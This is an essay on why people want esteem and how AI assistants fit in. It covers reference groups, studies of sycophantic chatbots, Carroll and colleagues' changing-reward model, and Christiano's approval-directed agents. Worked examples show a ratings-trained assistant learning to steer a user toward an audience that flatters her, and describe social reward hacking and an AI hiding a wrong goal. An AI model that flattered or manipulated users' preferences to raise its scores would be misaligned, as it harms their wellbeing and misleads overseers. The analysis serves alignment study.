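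People also join some groups to get into others. *Reference Groups* describes the sociologist Eugene Litwak's idea of a "stepping-stone" group, which someone values because doing well in it will get her into the next one. A junior doctor may try to impress her ward partly because she hopes to join a research institute. She may adopt the institute's opinions before anybody there has heard of her, which Merton called anticipatory socialisation. The current-group reading doesn't cover this, since she is already trying to deserve the approval of a group she hasn't joined. Hyman (1960) thought imagination made such choices possible, because a person can picture many more groups than she ever meets.

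If the esteem of strong colleagues is partly an investment, Carstensen's theory suggests that a young doctor with forty years of work ahead of her might accept a low rank in a strong institute, but at sixty prefer a small hospital where the staff look up to her. Her desire for esteem could be equally strong at both ages. Frank's comparison of occupations can't test this, because he didn't follow the same workers as they grew older.

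Because people choose their groups, it is hard to tell how a group changes them. A liberal woman with liberal friends may have chosen them for their politics or adopted her politics from them. The economist Bruce Sacerdote (2001) avoided this problem by studying first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigned room-mates more or less at random, so they could not have chosen each other for being alike. Room-mates influenced each other's grades and whether they joined fraternities, but not their choice of major.

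## Praise from machines

In Robert Frank's account, a person who wants to be near the top of a group has to pay for it, because others won't stay at the bottom without compensation. A chatbot will praise her for free. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports that 12% of teenagers in the United States and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Those figures don't show how many of them care about a machine's opinion, since a commuter can talk to the same ticket clerk every morning without wanting his admiration. A machine is part of the audience whose esteem a person wants only if she would give something up for its good opinion or would mind losing it.

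It isn't clear that a chatbot has opinions. But a person can want what she takes to be a chatbot's good opinion either way, just as the soprano enjoyed the applause of strangers before she learned that her brother had hired them.

### Machine friends and made-to-order admirers

In *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* (LessWrong, January 2025), Matthew Barnett argues against the prediction that once machines can supply every material need, status will be the only scarce thing left and people will spend their time competing with one another for it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) He expects AIs to join people's social lives as friends, lovers and rivals, and thinks they could become the vast majority of people's social contacts. Developers can train them to be patient, funny and brave, and he sees no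 reason why a silicon mind should be less real than one made of cells. He also expects people to upgrade their own minds so radically that today's status games will no longer interest them.

Barnett asks readers to imagine discovering that their closest friend has always been a robot. He suspects that most would still care about the friend, and he may be right. But someone could keep her affection for the friend and no longer feel esteemed by it. She might still love the robot but wonder whether its makers had designed it to laugh at her jokes.

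Several readers replied that AIs would make poor competitors. One said they would always win, like professional basketball players against toddlers. Another said that people would ban them, as they ban athletes who take drugs, and that nobody thinks the chess computer Deep Blue has high status. These objections suggest that a machine's admiration won't impress anybody else, but they don't rule out AIs as an audience, since skating judges don't have to skate.

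A different critic thought that AI friends would be too pliable and have no lives of their own. Developers could train one to seem independent, but its independence would then come from what its users wanted. Barnett answered that many people value authenticity, so companies will have a reason to build AIs that really are independent. Another respondent doubted that any known training method could do this, and pointed out that people who want authentic friends already have human ones. Independence probably matters more for esteem than for company, because a yes-man may be excellent company even though he would admire someone whatever they did.

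Another commenter predicted that if AIs made people feel loved and safe, most would stop caring much about status. That could happen if Leary and Gabriel are right that people often seek achievement to be accepted. In that case, AIs would weaken the desire for esteem without satisfying it.

A bolder proposal on the same forum is to build machines that admire people, so that everyone can have high status. Its argument has two steps. First, people judge themselves against their own social circle, so an emperor of the universe doesn't harm the self-esteem of people whose friends never mention him. Second, evolution couldn't give the brain an exact way to detect human beings, so the brain relies on rough signs, and people have treated animals and even objects as persons. A well-designed machine could therefore satisfy the need for esteem, perhaps better than a human could. If the machines weren't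 conscious, or simply loved admiring people, nobody would suffer from having low status.

The first step could be true without the second, because the first concerns comparison groups and the second concerns audiences. Byrnes's theory gives the second some support, because the inborn detectors it proposes respond to simple cues. But the reward also depends on how important the encounter feels, and an encounter with an admirer who can never refuse, leave or disapprove may not feel important. One critic thought the idea reflected the peculiarities of the people proposing it rather than human nature.

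The proposal also puts the user in the position of Hegel's master. She has to believe that her admirers don't matter to avoid cruelty, but she can't enjoy their esteem unless she feels that they do. She might manage both, since people cry over characters they know are fictional.

### The same words from a person or a machine

Experimenters can test whether the source of a message matters by keeping the words the same and changing only whether it is labeled as written by a human or an AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) summarizes research on supportive messages by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) and Rubin and colleagues (2025). According to this summary, people find identical messages less empathic and supportive when they think an AI wrote them, and even an unprompted suspicion that an AI was involved makes a message seem less supportive. *People choose to receive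 human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that AI messages tend to get better ratings than human ones, so the AI label removes part of that advantage.

Those results concern empathy, not esteem. A nurse can feel for a patient she considers a fool, and a chess master can admire an opponent without caring how he feels. The label might matter less for praise, because a judge doesn't need feelings to recognise a correct proof.

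Vu and colleagues' own experiment did include praise. They gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text, in which the students explained what short pieces of code did. The students believed that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher typed both tutors' messages, which included praise such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" The median score for feeling connected to the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the supposed human and 16 for the supposed AI. The median score for feeling competent was 10 out of 12 for both. No difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four outcomes.

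In interviews, one student said that the AI's "nice thinking" gave them more motivation to continue, and another gained confidence from its compliments. But four students found the human more motivating, and eleven questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. We can't tell from the questionnaire whether students felt esteemed, because the researchers had dropped the one item about being told you are good at what you do.

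Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor. One said they could make many mistakes with an AI "and it wouldn't judge". This may be the study's most useful clue, since people usually fear the contempt of those whose admiration they want. A student who doesn't mind looking stupid in front of the AI probably gives its opinion little weight. The remark isn't conclusive, because a child may want her grandmother's praise while being sure that her grandmother will never think badly of her. The study was also small, and several students thought the human tutor sounded like an AI, which could have hidden a real difference.

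Vu and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith, in which some students who thought a computer had assessed their essays discounted its praise because they assumed it was programmed to say the same thing to everybody. That objection would also apply to a teacher who wrote "excellent" on every essay. A current chatbot can comment on specific parts of an essay, which makes its praise look more discriminating, even if it praises nearly everyone.

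Brain responses to praise also seem to depend on its reliability. *Sincere praise and flattery* reports that reward-related areas responded more strongly to sincere praise than to flattery. It also reports an emotional effect that depended on the praise being positive and was stronger in people who especially sought praise. Some people may therefore enjoy flattery for its warmth even when they can't learn anything from it.

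Some evidence suggests that the number of admirers also matters. *Two is better than one* reports that participants praised by artificial agents improved more at a motor skill between the first and second days than those who got no praise. Two agents had a greater effect than one, even though the total amount of praise was the same. If the praise had worked only as information, dividing it between two agents shouldn't have helped. But the experiment measured learning, and a person can learn faster after praise without caring who gave it.

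### What flattering chatbots do to their users

AI researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy", and training on users' approval can produce it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

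Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point, or 25%, more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher.

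The chatbot's approval led people to share its favourable opinion of what they had done, as Hume would have expected if machine approval works like human approval. This approval is closer to esteem than empathy is, because the chatbot was evaluating their actions. But someone who has fallen out with her sister may just want to hear that her sister is wrong, and would be equally pleased to read it in a book.

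The increase in trust is a problem for the admired-judge reading. If people value praise from those whose judgement they respect, the respect should come first. Here, the approval seems to have produced some of the trust. A researcher who measured trust only at the end could mistake trust that came from the chatbot's approval for the reason people valued that approval.

Flattery doesn't always raise people's confidence more than other conversations do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they discussed an opinion with an AI. The increase didn't differ significantly between the objective, ordinary and sycophantic versions of the AI, although participants rated the objective version lower for respect. Cheng and colleagues measured people's belief that they had behaved well, which is different from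 confidence in an opinion.

Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to measuring esteem itself. They separated "esteem support" (validation and recognition of a person's strengths) from emotional support (understanding and care). In their first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important each kind of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI. They rated esteem support as 0.64 standard deviations more important from a person than from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, and those with the sycophantic AI reported 0.73 standard deviations more esteem support.

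So people said they wanted esteem mainly from other people, but noticed it when a machine offered it. The second result doesn't show that they valued the machine's esteem as much as a friend's, because people can report receiving a lot of something without having wanted it. Nobody in that study received the same praise from a person either, so it can't compare the two.

In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the AI they most wanted to keep using. They were more likely than people who chose the others to say that it understood them best, so they seem to have wanted understanding more than admiration.

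Users report that compliments from AI help. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study, describes an AI that told someone it was "monumental" to have submitted a research proposal in difficult circumstances. Many participants felt reassured and motivated after such conversations, though the diaries can't show how they would have felt if a friend had said the same thing. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual paper, cites a study suggesting that people with low self-esteem are more likely to overvalue an AI's validation. This fits Smith's view that people rely most on others' opinions when they are least sure of themselves.

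A chatbot may have an advantage over a human flatterer. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), users generally don't think an AI has a strategic motive for praising them, whereas a rich man may wonder what his dinner guests want. The company that runs the chatbot can still profit if users keep coming back.

### An audience that can change its own weight

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that designers often assume a person's preferences are set before she uses a system and aren't changed by it. They argue that a long relationship with an AI can change both what she wants and how she judges whether she is getting it. They call one danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that it scores well in the short term, at the expense of her long-term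 wellbeing.

Suppose Ruth gives her two seniors' opinion a weight of 0.8 and a chatbot's a weight of 0.2. Her seniors' esteem for her work is 3 units, and the chatbot expresses 9. The total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2. If months of pleasant conversation with the chatbot reverse the weights, the total rises to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8, although nobody thinks better of her work. As in Priya's case, the higher total doesn't mean that Ruth is better off. But a system designed to maximise that total would score higher by making her care less about her seniors' opinion.

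Kirk and colleagues' argument is conceptual, but Ibrahim and colleagues' largest study partly tests it. The study had 1,364 participants in four groups. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI in twelve sessions over three weeks, and the fourth had no AI. Participants were slightly more inclined to take such problems to friends and family than to their assigned AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life (5.51 compared with 5.70), though it spent no less time with other people.

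These effects are small, and they concern advice and company. Three weeks of validation didn't lead people to rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person. The researchers instructed the AI to agree with users, so the study can't show that a system would learn to change people's preferences for its own reward. It does suggest that a new source of approval can affect how people feel about the sources they already had.

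### What each reading predicts

On the current-group reading, machine praise should matter once a person counts the machine as one of her group, even if it praises everybody. That fits the popularity of the sycophantic chatbot, but it fits less well with the students who talked to both tutors for the same amount of time and doubted only the AI's ability to care. A defender could say that the students hadn't accepted the AI as a member of their group, but would then need evidence for this other than the doubt itself.

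On the fixed-group reading, a chatbot can't replace the people whose esteem someone first wanted. But a child who grows up with a particular AI could want that AI's good opinion for life, and a friendlier new version would then be no substitute. Kirk and colleagues mention users who grieved when a companion service closed. Their grief shows attachment to a particular system, but it doesn't show that they wanted its admiration.

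On the admired-judge reading, the value of a machine's praise depends on how well the machine judges. A chess player should then value a program's approval above a grandmaster's if the program plays better than any human. Many players would probably still prefer the grandmaster's. If so, competence isn't enough, and they want a good opinion from someone who can also be impressed.

None of these experiments asked people to give anything up for a machine's esteem. Suppose a pianist has made two recordings and already knows which is better. A researcher could ask how much she would pay for a judge to hear the better one. The judge could be a respected teacher, an AI whose verdicts usually match those of expert juries, or an AI that praises everyone. The judge would never report back or speak to anyone else, so she would be paying only for the judge's good opinion. If she paid for the teacher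 and the accurate AI but not for the AI that praises everyone, that would support the admired-judge reading. If she paid only for the teacher, she would not yet value the machines' esteem, even if she enjoyed talking to them.

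## Serving a person whose audience changes

A chatbot that praises Priya may become one of her audiences, but an assistant that sorts her invitations and answers her messages has to work out whose esteem she wants and help her get it.

Suppose an AI assistant learned Priya's preferences when she was sixteen and gave her school friends' opinion a weight of 0.8. She is now twenty and studying maths at university. While she is in the mountains without a signal, she receives two invitations for the same evening, and both need an answer that day. Her old friends want her to play the guitar at a reunion concert, and her seminar group wants her to give a talk. Assume the concert would earn her the same esteem as the guitar once did, and the talk the same as the maths prize. With her weights from sixteen, the concert is worth 5.0 and the talk 2.4. If she now gives the seminar group a weight of 0.8,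 the concert is worth 2.0 and the talk 6.6.

On a strict fixed-group reading, Priya still wants her friends' esteem above all, so the assistant should accept the concert. On the current-group reading, she still wants the esteem of whatever group she belongs to, as she did at sixteen, but that group has changed, so the assistant should accept the talk. On the admired-judge reading, it would have to find out whose judgement she respects now. The assistant couldn't work out which reading was true from more data from when she was sixteen.

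If the assistant can reach Priya, it should usually leave the decision to her. But it also makes hundreds of small choices without asking her, such as whose messages to put at the top of her phone, and these can affect whose opinion she comes to care about.

### An audience that praises anything

Suppose the music club whose members applaud everything moves online. Each month the assistant either leaves Priya alone or steers her towards the club by showing her its messages first. After a month of steering, she cares most about the club's opinion. After a month without it, she cares most about the seminar group's. How she rates a month depends on which audience she cares about when it begins:

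| | Assistant leaves her alone | Assistant steers her towards the club |
|---|---|---|
| Priya when she cares about the seminar | 5 | −3 |
| Priya when she cares about the club | 2 | 9 |

She starts out caring about the seminar. If the assistant leaves her alone for six months, her ratings total 6 × 5 = 30. If it steers her every month, she dislikes the first month and enjoys the other five, and the total is −3 + 5 × 9 = 42. The two policies tie at 15 over three months, and steering scores higher over any longer period. A system trained to maximise the sum of her ratings over six months would therefore learn to steer her, even if nobody designed it to manipulate people.

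The club produces higher ratings because its admiration is easy to get. The seminar group admires Priya only when her work is good, and the assistant can't do much about that. In the experiments with sycophantic chatbots, people only slightly changed where they turned for advice, so Priya's conversion is unrealistically fast. But a slower one would give the system the same incentive over a longer period.

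### Whose ratings should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of cases like this. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues allow the reward function to change. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

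- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods
- *A*, the system's possible actions
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads to the world *s*′ and the cognitive state θ′
- *R*θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

Priya's case has one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions, and the table above gives both reward functions. Each function covers all the actions, including those the assistant takes while she is in the other cognitive state. For example, seminar Priya thinks it is terrible for the assistant to steer her once she already belongs to the club.

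A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Priya's case is ambiguous because seminar Priya would rate six months of being left alone above six months of steering (30 versus −18), while club Priya would rate the steering higher (54 versus 12). The designers therefore have to choose an objective that specifies whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and the table applies them to Priya, assuming that she would keep caring about the seminar if the assistant did nothing.

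| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Priya's at each moment | Steers her (42 against 30) | It makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | Priya's at the end, applied to the whole period | Steers her (54 against 30) | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Priya's at the start, applied to the whole period | Leaves her alone | It holds her to preferences she may outgrow |
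| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each moment without the assistant | Leaves her alone | It can't help her improve on how she would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Priya's at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves her alone | It rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | Priya's now, for the next step only | Leaves her alone, but would keep her in the club if she had already joined | It ignores later costs |
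| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state the designers choose | Depends on their choice | They may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | All those she could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves her alone | It may forbid almost everything |

Final reward favours manipulation even more than real-time reward does. A single month of steering scores 9 if the new club member judges it, while a month of leaving her alone scores 5. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people compare answers after reading them and can be flattered into rating one higher. Recommender systems trained on clicks are closer to real-time reward. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how people give feedback.

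Initial reward seems safer because the assistant ignores any new preferences Priya acquires, so it gains nothing by changing them. But an assistant that judged everything by what she wanted at sixteen would still be accepting concerts for her when she was forty. It would treat her as if the fixed-group reading were true of her, even if it wasn't. Asking her again every year might not help, because if she had joined the club by then, she would ask to stay.

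Initial reward can also push someone away from his initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Their imaginary assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he hates it. By his original standards, the assistant should keep encouraging him, although he now rates every period of his life at −10.

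Shortening the system's planning period doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them, changing the person is always worthwhile for a real-time system if it plans over a long enough period and her average rating would be higher afterwards. But a system that plans only one step ahead can also do harm. For example, it may recommend clickbait to get an immediate click, even if this makes the user distrust its later recommendations.

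ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. The rule forbids steering, because each month of it lowers seminar Priya's total by 8. It would allow the assistant to remind her of deadlines if both seminar Priya and club Priya were glad of the reminders. If leaving the invitations to the concert and the talk unanswered is worth nothing, then accepting either is an improvement by her weights at sixteen and by her weights at twenty, so the rule permits both. But it doesn't settle the choice between them, because each set of weights favours a different event.

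### The same numbers with a better teacher

The four ratings could be exactly the same if the assistant sent Priya to a strict teacher instead of the club. Suppose she finds the first month with him miserable, but soon cares about his opinion more than anyone's and is glad that the assistant kept sending her back. Most people would want the assistant to steer her towards the teacher but not towards the club, yet any objective that uses only those ratings would give the same recommendation in both cases.

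Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples. In one, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which he wants more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa, after which she is glad of the exercise and wants more nudges. The two cases are mathematically identical, but many people would approve only of the second. Priya's teacher differs from the club in that his praise depends on how good her work is, and her ratings don't record this difference.

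Another weakness of the real-time total is that it adds ratings from two different states of mind. As with Priya's values at fourteen and seventeen, we could halve both of club Priya's ratings without changing the preferences they describe. Six months of steering would then score −3 + 5 × 4.5 = 19.5, and the assistant should leave her alone. So the assistant's decision depends on how the two states' ratings are scaled against each other, and her preferences within each state don't determine that.

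An engineer could include Priya's cognitive state in the description of the world and use one reward function for everything, much as Kolm turns changing preferences into constant ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that this doesn't avoid the problem. If the function rates each month by the preferences she has that month, it is the same as real-time reward. If it doesn't, the designers still have to decide whose ratings it uses.

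### Past desires and future selves

Parfit discussed the would-be poet in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked whether a person's past desires give him any reason to act now. The young man's desire to be a poet doesn't depend on whether he will still want it later. But when he is older and no longer cares, few people would say he ought to start writing poems. This seems clearest when the old desire rested on a judgement the person has since given up. If Priya wanted her friends' admiration because she thought they knew what was worth doing, and she no longer thinks so, the assistant has little reason to go on pursuing it for her.

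On the fixed-group reading, however, she still wants their admiration at twenty, even if that desire rarely affects what she does. The assistant therefore needs to find out whether she still has the desire before anyone decides how much a past desire should count.

People sometimes ask others to hold them to their present desires. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears he will become more conservative with age, so he signs a document now and makes his wife promise not to let him revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Priya at sixteen might similarly tell her assistant never to let her turn down her old friends. Her request seems weaker than the nobleman's, because his wife's promise protects his ideals and the peasants who would benefit from them, while Priya's friends would probably manage without her as a guitarist.

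In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person should decide by taking a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. If the assistant gives Priya at sixteen a weight of *v* and Priya at twenty a weight of 1 − *v*, then

value of the concert = 5.0*v* + 2.0(1 − *v*) = 2.0 + 3.0*v*

value of the talk = 2.4*v* + 6.6(1 − *v*) = 6.6 − 4.2*v*

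The two are equal when *v* is about 0.64, so the assistant should accept the concert only if the sixteen-year-old's wishes count for nearly twice as much as the twenty-year-old's. Pettigrew's method has the advantage of making the assistant's designers state the weights openly, but they still need some other way to choose them. The method also requires the same common scale as real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, she may keep abandoning plans halfway through.

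Future selves are especially hard to weigh when the assistant can influence which of them will exist. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. But if Priya were nudged into joining the club, she would then say it had made her better off. Pettigrew therefore proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. This test rules out nudging Priya toward the club, but it also rules out nudging her toward the strict teacher, because she would have said no before meeting him.

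### Preferences that form along the way

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including while researchers ask about them. For instance, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. If Priya is unsure whose opinion matters to her, the assistant may help settle the question by offering her a choice between the concert and the talk.

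Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences, since that influence is unavoidable. One of their conditions, "reflective endorsement", requires that a person not be too dissatisfied when she looks back on what happened. But they judge this by her preferences at the end of the period, as final reward does, so a contented member of the club would meet the condition.

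They would also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. Suppose that Priya would have given the club's opinion a weight of 0 without the assistant, and that the designers allow a difference of at most 0.3 in any month and a total of 1.5 over six months. The assistant could raise the weight to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3, and keep it there for the remaining three months. These limits slow the strict teacher's influence as much as the club's. Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline for education, such as the influence of a human tutor, but somebody then has to decide what counts as education.

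Another of their conditions separates the two cases better. A system must not increase a person's factual errors about things that shape her preferences. If the club's praise wrongly persuades Priya that she is a brilliant guitarist, the assistant has broken this rule by steering her to the club, whereas the teacher's criticism makes her beliefs about her playing more accurate. The test is incomplete, because Priya might know that the club praises everyone and enjoy it anyway, like the soprano who pays strangers to clap. Still, it can protect her from many flatterers without anyone first having to settle whose esteem she ought to want.

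Kanwal and Tran propose that a system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. While Priya is in the mountains, the assistant could ask both groups for another day, even though neither reading of what she wants calls for this. Kanwal and Tran offer all of these conditions as a sketch and haven't tested them on people.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. When a person's preferences change because she has learned more, an assistant can allow for this by asking what she would want if she were better informed. But her values can also change without her becoming better or worse informed, and then her preferences alone don't determine whether the assistant should serve the earlier ones or the later ones. Averaging them would also treat her as a series of separate people,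 although she has only one life to live.

They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. They think a good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain what someone wants or assume her preferences in one setting apply in another. It leaves hard choices to her and helps her make them well, lets her values develop without manipulating her, and respects other people. Priya's assistant would tell her about both invitations, perhaps remind her what she said about her friends at sixteen, and let her choose.

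This removes the incentive that caused the trouble with the club, because the designers would no longer score the assistant on Priya's ratings. They would still need to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, a distinction Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build into their description of a good assistant. But people already judge human assistants, tutors and friends by such standards without a formula. For example, most people could easily explain what was wrong with a secretary who hid a student's post from her seminar group and passed on only her fan mail.

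### When one person's success is another's failure

So far the assistant has had to consider only Priya. But part of what she wants may be a positional good, which is worth having only if other people have less of it. Suppose she and Omar both want to be the most admired student in their seminar.

The economist John Harsanyi held that a good society should maximise a weighted sum of what its members want, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based morality on goodwill towards other people, and thought goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help her hurt another.

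The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, showed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that ordinary pride and envy can have the same effect as malice. In his formula, applied to these two students,

Priya's utility = *w*(P) + *c* × *w*(O) − *e* × [*w*(O) − *w*(P)] + *p* × [*w*(P) − *w*(O)]

Here *w*(P) and *w*(O) are Priya's and Omar's wellbeing, *c* is how much she cares about him, *e* is her envy and *p* is her pride. If *c* is 0.1, *e* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.3, her utility is 1.5*w*(P) − 0.4*w*(O). She cares about Omar a little, but an assistant could still raise her utility by 4 units just by making him 10 units worse off.

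If Omar feels the same way about Priya as she does about him, their pride and envy cancel out when we add their utilities together, and the total is 1.1 times their combined wellbeing. Leaving out pride and envy would then make no difference to what a system should do for the pair. It would make a difference if one of them were more envious than the other. If Omar has no pride or envy but cares about Priya as much as she cares about him, the total is 1.6*w*(P) + 0.6*w*(O). A system that maximised this total would spend an hour helping Priya even if the same hour would do Omar twice as much good. Counting envy therefore favours the more envious person, which is a good reason to exclude it.

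But excluding envy and malice doesn't remove the conflict. Runners can all want to win a race without wishing each other harm, but they can't all win. Phil Goetz, who writes on LessWrong, has made a similar objection to the hope that an AI could satisfy everybody's values. If Priya and Omar both value high rank, they have a value in common, but each wants to be the one at the top.

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish "direct alignment", in which an AI system pursues the goals of whoever operates it, from "social alignment", in which it also considers everyone else it affects. The difference matters if Priya and Omar each have an assistant. Suppose that being the most admired student is worth 10 units, and that a student gives up 3 units of sleep and free time to prepare a talk to the highest standard. The table gives Priya's expected result first and Omar's second,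 assuming that equal preparation gives them equal chances.

| | Omar prepares normally | Omar prepares to the highest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Priya prepares normally | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Priya prepares to the highest standard | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Priya and Omar each gain 2 units by preparing harder, whatever the other does. If each had an assistant that served only its own user, both assistants would recommend extra work, and Priya and Omar would each end up with 2 units instead of 5. Korinek and Balwit argue that conflicts of this kind need outside rules, such as laws and social norms, because a better understanding of what each user wants won't remove them. The seminar could agree to limit how long anyone spends preparing a talk, but it shouldn't do so too hastily, because the audience learns from well-prepared talks. If the extra preparation is worth more to the other students than the 6 units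 Priya and Omar lose between them, the competition does more good than harm.

### Whether more groups mean more winners

One reply is that people can compete in different groups. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that differences in self-esteem would matter less in a society whose members disagreed about which abilities were important. More people could then find something they did well that some others valued.

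Splitting a group of a hundred people into ten groups of ten raises the number who come first from one to ten, but it raises the number who come last by just as much, and fifty people are still in the bottom half of their group. Letting people belong to several groups works better. If each of the hundred joins ten groups of ten, there are a hundred groups, so everybody could in principle be first in one of them. A person would then be content if she gave most weight to the group in which she did best.

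Judging by the student groups, local standing seems to matter to people's happiness. But the German pilots kept comparing themselves with former comrades, so dividing people into groups doesn't always stop them from comparing themselves with outsiders. On the admired-judge reading, it also matters which group someone comes first in. The best violinist in a village may care only about the opinion of the conservatoire that rejected her. An assistant asked to find Priya a group that ranked her highly would soon find the club.

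Also, only part of the desire for esteem is competitive. A seminar can think highly of both Priya and Omar, just as every private soldier who stands his ground can keep his honour. An assistant that helped Priya do work worth admiring would serve a wish that Omar could share without either of them losing, which isn't true of her wish to be ranked above him.

### Moral views as moves for status

Rules for assistants, and decisions about which preferences to exclude, depend on people's moral views. In *Morality Is Scary* (2021), a LessWrong post that draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, Wei Dai worries that most people get these views by competing for status in groups that reward certain opinions. Many people who work on AI imagine that people want to find out what is right and would correct their moral mistakes if they could, but Wei Dai suspects that this is true of only a small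 minority.

This is a problem for proposals to give AI systems an idealised version of human values. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Priya's seminar group despises anyone who works for a bank, and she has come to think such work is wrong. If she thinks so because of what she believes banks do, learning more about banking might change her mind. But if she holds the view because the group admires people who hold it, making her more like the person she wishes she were could strengthen it, since she may wish to be someone the group would admire.

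Wei Dai's worry doesn't show that such views are false. Someone can adopt a view to please an audience and later hold it for reasons that don't depend on that audience, as one Bennington student said she did.

One way to test his worry would be to run the idealisation on two hypothetical copies of Priya, one who stayed with her old friends and one who joined the seminar. Both would get the same facts and as much time to think as they liked. If they reached the same view of banking, the audience probably didn't determine the result. If each reached a more sophisticated version of her own group's view, Wei Dai would be right about her, and the procedure would have preserved her group's standards. Nobody can run this test on a real person, but researchers could compare people who joined different groups by chance, as Sacerdote did with room-mates at Dartmouth.

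If the two copies disagreed, removing every view that an audience had influenced wouldn't be enough. Priya may have learned to check her proofs honestly because her teachers would have thought less of her if she hadn't. An idealised Priya who had never cared what anyone thought might not object to banks or to cheating.

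## Artificial agents that seek approval

Priya may have learned to check her proofs because she wanted her teachers' good opinion. Some AI researchers have asked whether a machine could similarly learn to behave well by doing what somebody would approve of. Its designers would have to decide whose approval counts, and what happens when that person leaves or changes.

### Hugh and Arthur

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, imagined a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur, which follows one rule:

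chosen action = the action with the highest expected rating from Hugh, if he considered it at length

Ratings run from 0 to 1. Hugh doesn't normally give any, because Arthur predicts what they would be. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents even when he isn't working, and Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give if he had more time to think.

Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which does whatever best brings about some outcome. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, so it can't play a brilliant move that Hugh would never understand. But mistakes should do less damage with Arthur. A program with the wrong goal has a reason to hide this from the people who could correct it. If Hugh rates actions carelessly because he is apathetic, Arthur just works carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice.

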